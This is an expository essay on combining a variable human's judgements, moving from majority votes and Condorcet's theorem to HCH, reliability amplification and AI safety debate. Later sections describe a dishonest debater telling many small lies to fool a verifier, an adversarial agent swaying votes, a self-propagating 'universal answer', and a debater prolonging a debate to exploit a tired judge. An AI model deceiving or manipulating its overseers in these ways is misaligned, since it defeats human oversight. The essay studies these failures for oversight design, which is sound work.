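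Each summary is the best guess at Hugh's next answer under a different penalty for guessing wrong. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) combines several labels by choosing the one with the smallest total penalty against all of them. If every wrong guess carries the same penalty, this is the most common label. If the penalty is the distance between the guess and the answer, it is the median, and if the penalty is the square of that distance, it is the mean.

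Occasional mistakes affect the median and mode less than the mean. If Hugh rates an action 0.8 nine times and once enters 0 by mistake, the mean falls to 0.72, but the median and mode stay at 0.8. The median also requires only that the ratings have an order, and the mode doesn't require even that. Squaring Hugh's ratings out of ten reversed the order of two actions' averages, but their medians stay in order, going from 7 and 5 to 49 and 25.

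All three definitions also make the approval function deterministic again, as long as the designer has a rule for ties. But Arthur usually has to estimate Hugh's typical verdict from a few answers, and the majority of those answers can differ from it.

### How quickly repeated askings settle the verdict

Suppose Hugh gives a certain answer with probability *p* each time, independently of his other answers. In three askings, that answer wins if he gives it three times or exactly twice, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For any odd number of askings *n*, the probability that it wins is

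Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* askings get that answer.

| Chance of the answer each time | 1 asking | 3 askings | 5 askings | 9 askings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.621 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.099 |

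If Hugh has a fairly firm view, asking him nine times identifies it 98% of the time. If he gives his usual answer only 55% of the time, asking nine times is not much better than asking once, and reaching 98% would take about 420 repetitions. The closest decisions therefore require asking Hugh far more times than anyone could.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet drew an optimistic conclusion from this arithmetic in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for voters who each have the same probability *p* of being correct, where *p* is above one half, and who are correct or incorrect independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1, because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near *p*, which is more than half.

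To apply the theorem to Hugh, we treat his answers on different occasions as the voters and decide what "correct" means. If the correct verdict is whichever one he gives more often, *p* is above one half by definition. The theorem then shows only that asking him enough times will reveal his usual verdict, not that the verdict is a good one.

If the correct verdict is something else, such as the one he would give with every clause in mind, *p* can be below one half. Suppose the penalty clause is a good reason to reject the contract, and Hugh remembers it only three times in ten. The chance that a majority of his answers is correct then falls from 30% when he is asked once to under 10% when he is asked nine times (bottom row of the table). For some questions of value there may be no correct verdict apart from what people decide, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

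Independence fails when answers share a cause. The Encyclopedia's examples include shared evidence and shared surroundings such as noise or heat, which can make voters err together even if they never influence one another. Hugh's answers in one sitting all depend on his condition that day. Suppose again that he approves with probability 0.9 when rested and 0.3 when tired, and is rested on 70% of working days. Overall, he approves with probability 0.72, so approval is his usual verdict. The majority of nine answers matches that verdict 92% of the time if he gives them on separate days, but only 73% of the time if he gives them in one sitting.

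Adding more answers in the same sitting eventually lowers the chance of finding Hugh's usual verdict, which peaks at about 75% with three answers and then falls towards 70%, the share of days on which he is rested. A version of the theorem in the Encyclopedia allows for shared causes, but it requires voters' competence to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Hugh doesn't meet this condition, because he falls short by 0.2 whenever he is tired and never exceeds one half by exactly 0.2.

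The philosopher Dietrich (2008) argues that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises. Hugh's case shows why. Once we know that he is tired, his answers may be independent, but each is probably wrong. If we ignore his condition, each answer is probably right, but they are no longer independent. Asking him on separate days fixes this problem because it draws a new state each time, but it doesn't help if the contract comes with the same misleading summary every day.

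With more than two options, the most common answer isn't always the best estimate of the correct one. Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013), in *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, simulated ten voters ranking four options and found that plurality, which picks the option most often ranked first, was the worst of five methods at identifying the best option. They then asked people recruited online to rank puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, and pictures by the number of dots they contained. On these real votes, plurality compared well with the more complex methods, because people's errors didn't follow the standard models.

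### What the verdict leaves out

A majority vote turns 51% approval and 99% approval into the same verdict. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, illustrate this with two sets of ratings that have the same most common label, although it makes up a much larger share of one set. A machine that learns from the verdicts loses this information too. A predictor is calibrated if things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that predictors trained on majority labels were not calibrated, and that those trained on all the individual labels were closer to being so. Trained on Hugh's majority verdicts, Arthur's predictor would learn to predict the verdicts on both contracts with almost equal confidence.

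When Hugh's approval rate is near one half, by contrast, a small change in it can reverse the verdict. If the rate drops from 51% to 49%, his average approval falls by only 0.02, but Arthur goes from signing the contract to refusing it. The same sensitivity helps explain how removing inconsistent annotators could flip 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmful prompts. Ties make this problem worse. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that pairs of experts disagreed on 50.1% of items, so a tie-breaking convention would settle about half of the "majority" labels.

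These definitions also ignore the strength of an objection. Suppose Hugh rates an action 0.9 on nine occasions in ten. On the tenth he notices that it would bankrupt a supplier, is horrified, and rates it 0. The median and the mode are both 0.9, so Arthur would prefer this action to one that Hugh always rates 0.85. The average would favour the second action, by 0.85 to 0.81. Even if the scale let Hugh enter minus one million, the median would still be 0.9.

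This is the price of resisting slips, because a 0 that Hugh entered by accident would look exactly the same.

*Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* similarly argues that majority voting among people gives minorities too little influence and ignores how much the options matter beyond their rank. It considers choosing the option with the largest product of everyone's utilities. If we multiplied Hugh's ratings across his states in this way, one rating of 0 would make the product 0. His horror would then count, but a 0 given by mistake would also rule out the action.

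### Cyclic majorities within one person

If Hugh compares actions in pairs instead of judging them one at a time, as he has so far, his majority preferences may not form an order. Suppose he has three equally likely moods and a sensible ranking of actions A, B and C in each.

| Mood | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | A | B | C |
| Cheerful | B | C | A |
| Impatient | C | A | B |

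Arthur prefers A to B when he is cautious or impatient, which is two thirds of the time. He prefers B to C when he is cautious or cheerful, and C to A when he is cheerful or impatient. Each action therefore loses to another by two to one, so none is best. If he compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the comparisons determines the result.

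This is Condorcet's paradox of voting, with moods in place of voters. In an election, majority rule has virtues that compensate for the paradox. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* lists some of them, including anonymity, meaning it doesn't matter who casts which vote. Anonymity is much less attractive for moods, since a designer may have good reason to give impatient Hugh less weight.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, give the condition that rules out such cycles, which psychologists call weak stochastic transitivity. If P(AB) is the probability of choosing A over B, then whenever P(AB) and P(BC) are both at least one half, P(AC) must be too. Hugh violates this because P(AB) and P(BC) are both 2/3 but P(AC) is only 1/3. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober point out in *Transitivity of Preferences* that a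 person can break this condition without ever having cyclic preferences at a single moment, as Hugh does.

Cyclic majorities seem to occur in real people, though usually not for Hugh's reason. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter reanalysed data from Kalenscher and colleagues' *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, in which 30 people chose between each pair of five lotteries 20 times. A mixture of shifting rankings, each free of cycles, was the best model for six people, a single ranking with errors for eight, and models that allow cyclic preferences for seven. The evidence for the other nine was inconclusive.

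The results gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for ten of the 30. For eight of those ten, they also gave strong evidence against any mixture of sensible rankings, so moods like Hugh's could explain the cycles of only two. Choosing between the lotteries meant trading a bigger prize against a better chance of winning. Researchers use this design to provoke cycles, so everyday choices may produce fewer. The analysis also assumes that repeated choices are independent.

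A lack of cycles would not show that Hugh has one settled ranking either. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that several random ways of choosing among three options produce a consistent order with fairly high probability.

Ranking actions by their median ratings avoids cycles, because each action gets a single number and numbers can always be ordered. But the action with the higher median may not be the one Hugh prefers in most of his moods. Suppose he rates one action 1, 5 and 6 in his three moods, and another 2, 4 and 10 in the same moods. The first has the higher median, 5 against 4, but he prefers the second in two of the three moods.

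### The likeliest long answer

In designs such as HCH and QACI, Hugh gives written answers. These have no natural order and therefore no median, and no exact text is likely to have a majority. The remaining option is the mode, the most likely answer, which behaves strangely when answers are long.

Suppose Hugh writes a reply of 100 words and, at each point, uses his favourite word with probability 0.8. The likeliest exact text uses his favourite word every time. Its probability is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion, so he will almost certainly never write it. A typical reply uses a different word at about 20 points. If those words supply the qualifications and examples, the likeliest text will be blander than anything he would send.

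The mode, or most likely answer, can be the opposite of Hugh's usual verdict. Suppose he approves a proposal 90% of the time but never explains his reasons in the same words twice, and 2% of the time he writes only "No." Then "No." is his most likely exact answer.

One remedy is to group replies by meaning and choose the largest group, but the result then depends on how finely the replies are grouped. If "yes" and "yes, with a lower penalty" count as different answers, a large majority for signing may split into several groups, each smaller than the group of refusals. Rounding can change the result for numbers in the same way. If Hugh's five ratings are 0.20, 0.20, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.63, the mode is 0.20, but it becomes 0.6 if the ratings are rounded to one decimal place.

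### Thresholds, abstentions and further questions

A designer can reduce several of these problems by requiring more than a bare majority. If Arthur acts only when Hugh's approval rate is above 90%, he won't take the action that horrifies Hugh one time in ten. But the threshold must allow for slips. If Hugh presses the wrong button 12% of the time, Arthur will never act. A higher threshold also moves the sudden change in verdict from 50% to 90% without removing it, and it favours whatever happens when Arthur does nothing.

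Thresholds limit cycles too. Song and colleagues give an inequality that holds for any mixture of sensible rankings:

P(AB) + P(BC) − P(AC) ≤ 1.

Since P(AC) = 1 − P(CA), the three probabilities around a cycle can add up to at most 2, so they can't all be above two thirds. Hugh's three moods reach this limit exactly. If Arthur counts A as better than B only when Hugh prefers A more than two thirds of the time, a three-way cycle is impossible. With four actions, the threshold has to be three quarters to rule out four-way cycles as well.

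Even then, Arthur may not get a complete ranking. If Hugh is cautious half the time and in each of his two other moods a quarter of the time, he prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.75 each, but A to C with probability 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, Arthur would rank A above B and B above C, but could not rank A against C.

Arthur can also abstain when the vote is close. Suppose he asks Hugh on nine separate days and accepts a verdict only if at least seven answers agree. If Hugh gives his usual answer 80% of the time, Arthur reaches the opposite verdict in 0.03% of cases, compared with 2% under a simple majority, but he abstains in 26%. If Hugh gives his usual answer 55% of the time, Arthur abstains in 80% of cases, and a quarter of the verdicts he does reach are the opposite of Hugh's usual answer. Abstaining is useful only if there is something safe to do in the meantime, such as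 leaving the contract unsigned.

Extra questions can be saved for cases where the verdict is still in doubt. Mao and colleagues describe a common scheme, best three out of five, which collects three votes and adds more only if those three disagree. It always gives the same verdict as five votes. If Hugh gives his usual answer 80% of the time, he has to be asked 3.6 times on average, and at 55% he has to be asked 4.1 times. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a more elaborate version in simulations, collecting labels for each image until an estimate of confidence passes a threshold. With fairly accurate labellers, it needed 2.75 labels per image, while the next most efficient method needed 4.78.

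The designer must fix the stopping rule in advance, and the rule must treat approvals and rejections alike. Suppose Hugh approves a payment only 40% of the time, and the applicant may resubmit it until approvals outnumber rejections. The chance that they ever will is 0.4/0.6, or two in three, so the applicant will probably get a majority for a payment that Hugh rejects more often than not.

### One label on more items

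Repeating a question leaves fewer answers to collect on other questions. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this trade-off when the aim is to find which of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, is more accurate. The total number of labels is fixed, and each label is correct with a probability above one half. One can collect a single label on each of many items, or several labels on each of fewer items and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt prove that if the total is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better classifier.

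A rough calculation for three labels per item explains why. If each label is correct with probability *q*, taking the majority of three multiplies the better classifier's average lead on the test by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1.32 at *q* = 0.8 and at most 1.5. Testing three times as many items instead multiplies the lead relative to the noise by √3, about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt's proof is more precise and covers only large budgets, but they also checked more than four billion combinations of values numerically and found no exception.

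The result can fail if wrong labels tend to favour the worse classifier, or if new items are expensive. Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where the goal is to measure a classifier's accuracy precisely rather than rank classifiers. They don't settle whether the result holds for more than two categories. They suggest that collecting a third label only when the first two disagree might be competitive.

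Their purpose is to compare classifiers, and errors on individual items matter little for that because they average out over the whole test. Arthur needs a verdict on this contract, and Hugh's answers about a thousand others don't show whether his answer today was a slip. The theorem would be useful for choosing between two candidate predictors of Hugh's majority verdict. Even then, asking Hugh once about each of 900 contracts would be better than asking him nine times about each of 100.

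Later work on comparing AI systems has more mixed results. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible comparisons than fewer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the best split between items and ratings per item depends on the measure, and that measures sensitive to the whole spread of answers benefit most from more ratings per item. Korn and Welty advise adding items if the target is the majority vote, and raters if it is the range of opinion.

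That advice doesn't hold for every data set. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reliably separate two simulated AI models. When they scored the models against the most common label, one rating per item was best for a set of social media comments, but 40 was best for a set of chatbot conversations and 100 for a set of texts rated by people from 21 countries. This doesn't refute Dorner and Hardt's theorem, because the simulated models also gave several answers to each item, so extra answers made the models' verdicts steadier as well as the human ones. When the analysis accounted for the same raters labelling many items, the total needed for the social media comments rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

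Another purpose is to predict how a whole panel of people will label an item. In three collections of emotion labels, *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that the first extra label for an item improved the prediction at least two and a half times as much as the second. In all 15 comparisons, spreading the labelling budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

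Repeated labels can be more valuable when they are used for training. *How many labelers do you have?* finds that using every individual label works better than majority votes if the model's assumptions fit the data, but that majority votes are safer if they don't. Cheng and Duchi prove a stronger result for one way of ranking three or more options from pairwise choices. No convex training objective (the usual kind, with no false low points) is guaranteed to recover the right ranking from only one choice per case, but a simple objective can recover it when each case has at least as many choices as there are options.

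## Designs that combine many human answers

Some designs use Hugh's answers to produce further answers. In HCH, Hugh can consult a machine that imitates him, so each copy he consults may consult copies of its own. If Hugh's answers vary, so does the advice he receives, and the designer has to decide how to handle that variation at every level.

### HCH with a variable Hugh

Let P₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that Hugh gives answer *y* to question *x* unaided. At level *n*, he splits *x* into sub-questions *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, gets an answer *z*ᵢ to each from level *n* − 1, and then replies. If the copies answer independently,

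Pₙ(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ) Pₙ₋₁(*z*₁|*x*₁) … Pₙ₋₁(*z*ₖ|*x*ₖ),

where the sum runs over every possible set of sub-answers. (If Hugh also varies in how he splits the question, we average over the ways of splitting it too.) Each level's distribution therefore follows from the one below.

Suppose each copy passes a yes-or-no question down and reports the answer that comes back, but reverses it by mistake 10% of the time. If the bottom copy always says yes, the copy above it says yes 90% of the time, the next one 82%, and the tenth above the bottom only 55%.

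Variation also lets HCH contradict itself. A commenter on paulfchristiano's post notes that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. With a deterministic Hugh, this only wastes effort. But if Hugh judges the lemma true with probability 0.8, two calls return contradictory answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and ten calls all agree only 11% of the time. One branch may rely on the lemma while another relies on its negation, and the copy at the top may see only their conclusions. Storing the first answer or fixing the seed makes the branches consistent, but then they all use the wrong answer one time in five.

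### Chains of questions that never end

The formula starts from a bottom level, but ideal HCH has none. Another commenter, cousin_it, suggested that many different machines might satisfy the definition, some of them strange. Christiano (paulfchristiano) agreed that if chains of questions never end, specifying the human doesn't determine a unique HCH. He added that someone would have to rule out any bad solutions, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the good one by itself.

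In the simplest case, Hugh always passes the question on unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back. A machine that answers yes and one that answers no both satisfy the definition.

Variation can remove this ambiguity. Suppose Hugh passes the question to another copy of himself 90% of the time and otherwise answers it himself, saying yes with probability 0.8. The overall probability of yes must satisfy *p* = 0.9*p* + 0.1 × 0.8, whose only solution is *p* = 0.8. The chain now ends with probability 1, after ten copies on average.

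It doesn't always help, because Hugh may ask more than one question. If he answers unaided 40% of the time and otherwise asks two sub-questions, each copy leads to 1.2 more copies on average, and a third of consultations never finish.

The commenter's worst example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. Suppose it works 90% of the time. If Hugh consults one copy, the probability *u* that HCH returns the text must satisfy *u* = 0.9*u*, so *u* = 0. If he consults two copies, and the text has the same 90% chance of working when at least one of them returns it, then *u* = 0.9(1 − (1 − *u*)²). This has two solutions, 0 and about 0.89, so the text can sustain itself even though it sometimes fails.

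A designer could avoid the problem by limiting the number of levels or having Hugh ask only questions that are simpler than his own in some well-defined sense. One commenter suggests passing down a record of how each question arose, so that a copy can notice when a question depends on itself.

### Voting before or after combining

Suppose Hugh will sign the contract only if the price is fair, the schedule is realistic and the penalty clause is acceptable. He answers yes to each of these 60% of the time.

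The designer could ask each sub-question many times, take the majority answer to each, and then combine those answers. All three are yes, so HCH signs. The designer could instead run the whole process many times, with one answer to each sub-question per run, and take the majority of the final answers. If the answers to the sub-questions are independent, only 0.6³ = 21.6% of runs end in yes, so HCH refuses.

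The share of runs that end in yes also depends on how the answers go together.

| How Hugh's three answers are related | Runs ending in yes | Vote at each sub-question | Vote over whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | sign | refuse |
| One mood settles all three | 60% | sign | sign |
| He always objects to at least one | 0% | sign | refuse |

In the last row, voting on the sub-questions leads to signing a contract that Hugh would refuse in every run. All the rows have the same stochastic map.

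Which order is better depends on why Hugh's answers vary. If he thinks all three terms are fine and the rejections are slips, voting on each sub-question removes the slips before they affect the final answer. If each rejection reflects a real doubt that occurs to him only sometimes, voting on each sub-question discards all the doubts, even though most runs contain at least one.

Instead of voting on the sub-questions, the designer could pass their probabilities up. Multiplying the three gives 0.216, which matches the probability from running the whole process only if the answers are independent. If Hugh's mood determines every answer, the correct figure is 0.6.

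Christiano's practical versions of HCH differ in how they handle variation in human judgement. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the same system. If it outputs the likeliest answer, it effectively takes a vote at every level, but if it samples an answer, the variation passes upwards. In another version, a reinforcement learner looks for the output the human will rate highest. When ratings vary, the learner normally maximises their average, so it also summarises them at every level.

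### How slips accumulate

Voting at each step has a strong advantage when the variation comes from slips. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, Hugh slips on each with probability 1%, and any slip ruins the result. The task fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

If three copies do each step and the majority wins, a step goes wrong only when at least two copies slip, which has probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole task then fails about 3% of the time. Running the whole task three times and voting only on the final results also takes 300 answers. If the final answer is yes or no and any slip makes it wrong, each run is wrong 63% of the time and the majority is wrong 70% of the time.

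Real people may slip far more often than 1% of the time. In the text-labelling experiments, people appeared to depart from their usual answer about 15% of the time on deliberately difficult items. At that rate, a 100-step task would still fail 43% of the time with a vote of nine answers at every step. Using 15 answers per step would reduce this to about 6%.

These calculations also assume that the slips are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose instead that Hugh never slips on 99 of the steps but gets the other one wrong 60% of the time. His average error rate per step is only 0.6%, but a single run fails 60% of the time, and a best-of-three vote raises this to 65%. The fingerprint examiners' inconsistency was uneven in this way.

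HCH could involve far more than 100 steps. When a commenter asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had a day to think and could ask ten questions, Paul Christiano guessed that they could go from knowing no calculus to general relativity. That tree would contain about 1.1 billion person-days. Elsewhere, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. At that rate, the tree would include about 1,100 such days.

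### Reliability amplification

Christiano uses the term "reliability amplification" for building a much more reliable agent out of usually reliable ones. He models an unreliable agent as an adversary with a small probability ε and as well-meaning otherwise. In his proposal, three such agents discuss what to do and each suggests an action. They then vote for the ones they approve of, and the system picks at random among the suggestions with the most approvals.

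If ε is 1%, two or more of the three are adversaries only about 0.03% of the time. A single adversary matters more because it occurs about 3% of the time. If the group chose at random, the adversary's suggestion would win a third of the time, and the failure rate would be about 1% again. The vote therefore helps only if well-meaning agents can recognise bad suggestions better than chance. If they let the adversary win one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%, and repeating the procedure can lower it further.

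Ordinary computers also use triple voting to correct faults, but every fault-free computer gives the same answer, while people can give many different good ones. Christiano imagines agents that choose at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. HCH has this problem whenever Hugh replies in prose, because no two good replies will match word for word.

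On a long project, three agents may each propose a sensible first step towards a different plan. Once the group takes one agent's step, it depends on that agent to finish the plan, because the other two can't take over if that agent fails. Christiano proposes that the agents develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

The agents also need roughly equal abilities, because a much smarter adversary could sway the vote or suggest something harmful without the others noticing the harm. Checking each other also leaves the agents less time for the task. Christiano expects to alternate this procedure with one that makes the system more capable but less reliable. Suppose each gain in capability multiplies the failure rate by ten and each round of voting divides it by three. It then takes about 2.1 rounds of voting to bring the failure rate back down, so the system makes progress only if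 the gain in capability exceeds the capability lost in those rounds.

In this model, whether an agent fails doesn't depend on the question. But a question could contain a clever argument that convinces Hugh to sabotage the work. The same argument would convince ten copies of him, so voting wouldn't help. Christiano treats this as a separate problem, security amplification. He hopes to break questions into pieces too simple to contain such an argument, and accepts that this sacrifices some abilities. For example, a translator who never sees the whole sentence will translate it less well.

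Christiano notes that approval-directed agents already have some protection from rare failures. If Hugh's ratings lie between 0 and 1 and he goes wrong 1% of the time, his errors change the expected rating of any action by at most 0.01, so a terrible action should still get a low rating. But in the bridge example, the detour's expected rating was only 0.005 higher than crossing's, so an error of 0.01 could make Arthur cross.

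### Debate with a human whose answers vary

A debate can check a long chain of reasoning without a person checking every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a plan with *T* steps, some of which call for human judgement. One debater, Alice, says that carrying out the plan would produce "yes" at least two thirds of the time. The other debater, Bob, disputes this.

At each step, Alice states the probability that the result is yes, and the debaters draw the result with that probability. To keep the draw fair, each debater independently supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. This fraction is evenly distributed between 0 and 1 as long as one of them chose at random. If it is no more than Alice's probability, the result is yes; otherwise it is no. The debate then continues from that result.

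Bob should stop the debate if Alice states a wrong probability. The verifier then checks her probability against people's answers, as in the caffeine example, and she loses if it is too far off. If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

The danger is that Alice could tell many small lies. In the 100-step task, she could say that the chance of a slip at each step is 0% when it is really 1%. Together, these lies would raise the apparent chance of success from 37% to 100%.

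To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the plan is *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than *K*δ. For the contract with three independent sub-questions at 0.6, *K* = 2 is enough. For the 100-step task, *K* must be above 63, because a change of 0.01 per step changes the result's probability by 0.63. In general, *K* can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

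The verifier needs a number of human answers proportional to *K*², because detecting a lie half as large takes four times as many answers. For a given *K*, this number doesn't grow with the length of the plan, but with the constants in the proof, even *K* = 2 requires about 80 million answers to the disputed question. Those constants are loose, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, but whatever the constants, *K* = 64 would need about a thousand times as many answers as *K* = 2. The answers must also be independent.

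The honest debater is guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time. The verifier can make the verdict 99% reliable by repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result. Voting over whole runs works because each run is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one, which is not true of the 100-step task.

This kind of debate also settles the order of the two steps, because it combines human answers within each run before summarising across runs. The correct answer is yes if at least two thirds of runs would end in yes, and no if at most a third would. For the independent contract, 21.6% of runs would end in yes, so the correct answer is no. For the contract that depends on Hugh's mood, the figure is 60%, which falls between the thresholds, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

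The human effort required looks much smaller in a model where human answers don't vary. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the verifier has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the verifier reads his pointer and checks that step. Since a pointer to one of a million places takes about 20 bits, they conclude that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input. But one check is enough only if the step has a definite right answer. They leave open how many queries a debate needs when it also requires consulting people's values.

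### Probabilities from the other debater

Debates that break a claim into smaller claims face another problem, the obfuscated argument. Suppose Alice says that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find the factors, so her opponent, Bob, can't say which range she is wrong about.

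*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this by having Bob supply the probabilities. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice picks one to pursue and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. In the example above, with 100 ranges and one error that nobody can locate, Bob can give each sub-claim a 1% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and his estimate will be off by only 0.01, so she gains little. A human judges the last sub-claim, and the rewards grow from round to round so that a debater can't profit from lying early and telling the truth later.

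An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which is a stricter condition than *K*-Lipschitz. In the main theorem, if each sub-claim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ε/2, so errors shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion. With three true sub-claims and ε = 0.1, the conclusion's probability must change by less than 0.05. If all three sub-claims must hold, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.9 lowers the conclusion's probability to 0.73, which breaks the condition. If two out of three are enough, it falls only to 0.97.

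Bob's probabilities represent his own uncertainty, and the human in the main theorem gives one fixed answer to each question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as a random function only when they show how to make an unstable argument stable. They assume that each question has a correct answer, replace each question with several others that provide independent evidence for the same answer, and take the majority answer.

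The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If Hugh answers ten questions about a contract from the same misleading summary, he may get them all wrong, even though they may look like ten pieces of evidence. Stability is needed only for an honest Alice to win, and Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average without it. But once the designer relies on voting to provide stability, safety also depends on the evidence being independent.

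Li and colleagues later simplified the protocol so that Bob again chooses which sub-claim to pursue. If Alice says that two thirds of the published papers support her claim when a majority don't, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob can pick at random from the papers she counted, and he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one that doesn't support her claim. If her claim instead requires all *n* sub-claims to be true, his chance of picking a false one may be only 1/*n*.

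If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each of five levels, he catches a lie in at least one in 1,024 (4⁵) debates on average. About 4,700 debates would therefore give a 99% chance of catching a dishonest Alice. If each claim had 99 sub-claims, examining every branch would take 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues prove that no method that only queries human judgement can do fundamentally better than debate.

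Their model assumes that the human always gives the same answer to a given question. If the human instead slips 1% of the time on the final question, an honest Alice would lose about 47 of the 4,700 debates, so a single loss would no longer prove that she had lied. Taking the majority of five answers to each final question would reduce the chance that she loses even one debate to about 5%, but only if the slips are independent.

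### Errors that more sampling cannot remove

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) uses the same notation for a variable human, *H*: *X* → Δ*Y*, to distinguish random from systematic error. A system can overcome random error by asking the same question enough times. If *H* usually gives the wrong answer, repeating the question only confirms the mistake, so the system has to find different questions that lead to the right conclusion.

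Irving proposes assuming that people are systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, which need not be known. (Christiano's ε is a fraction of agents instead.) To make a debate robust to such errors, the rules let Bob rewrite the human's answers to any set of questions within that fraction. An unlimited Alice can then win exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

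Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can rewrite ten answers. If Alice's case requires a yes to all three questions about the contract, Bob can defeat it by rewriting one answer. If it requires a majority of 99 questions and 66 of the true answers support her, Bob would have to rewrite 17, so Alice wins.

Bob must also commit to a consistent set. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. The rules allow Bob to rewrite an answer only if Cliff, restarted from the saved copy each time, rejects the question. The judge can estimate how often Cliff rejects questions by giving him a random sample. The drawback is that Cliff has to work out in advance how to treat every question that might arise.

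How often people are wrong depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards unusual questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Irving points out that designers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

In the comments on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai raises the opposite problem. If the count covers every possible question, only a tiny fraction may be relevant to any particular dispute. With a million questions instead of 1,000, Bob could rewrite 10,000 answers, including all 99 that Alice needs, and defeat any argument she made.

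Wei Dai also asks how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known right answer to compare with the human's. The fingerprint researchers had an answer key, but nobody has one for whether Hugh should approve a contract.

Irving offers two partial solutions. For some questions, the designer can roughly estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with better ones from a larger team with more expertise and time, provided the designer knows how to weight the questions. Otherwise, the designer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the system can tolerate, which may be well below the rate at which people actually make mistakes.

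Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argues that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or stressed. Some of these mistakes are mostly random, but manipulation can push many answers in the same direction. Suppose Hugh is systematically wrong on 1% of questions when rested and 10% when tired. A debate designed for ε = 1% would then be safe only while he is rested, and a dishonest debater could gain by prolonging it.
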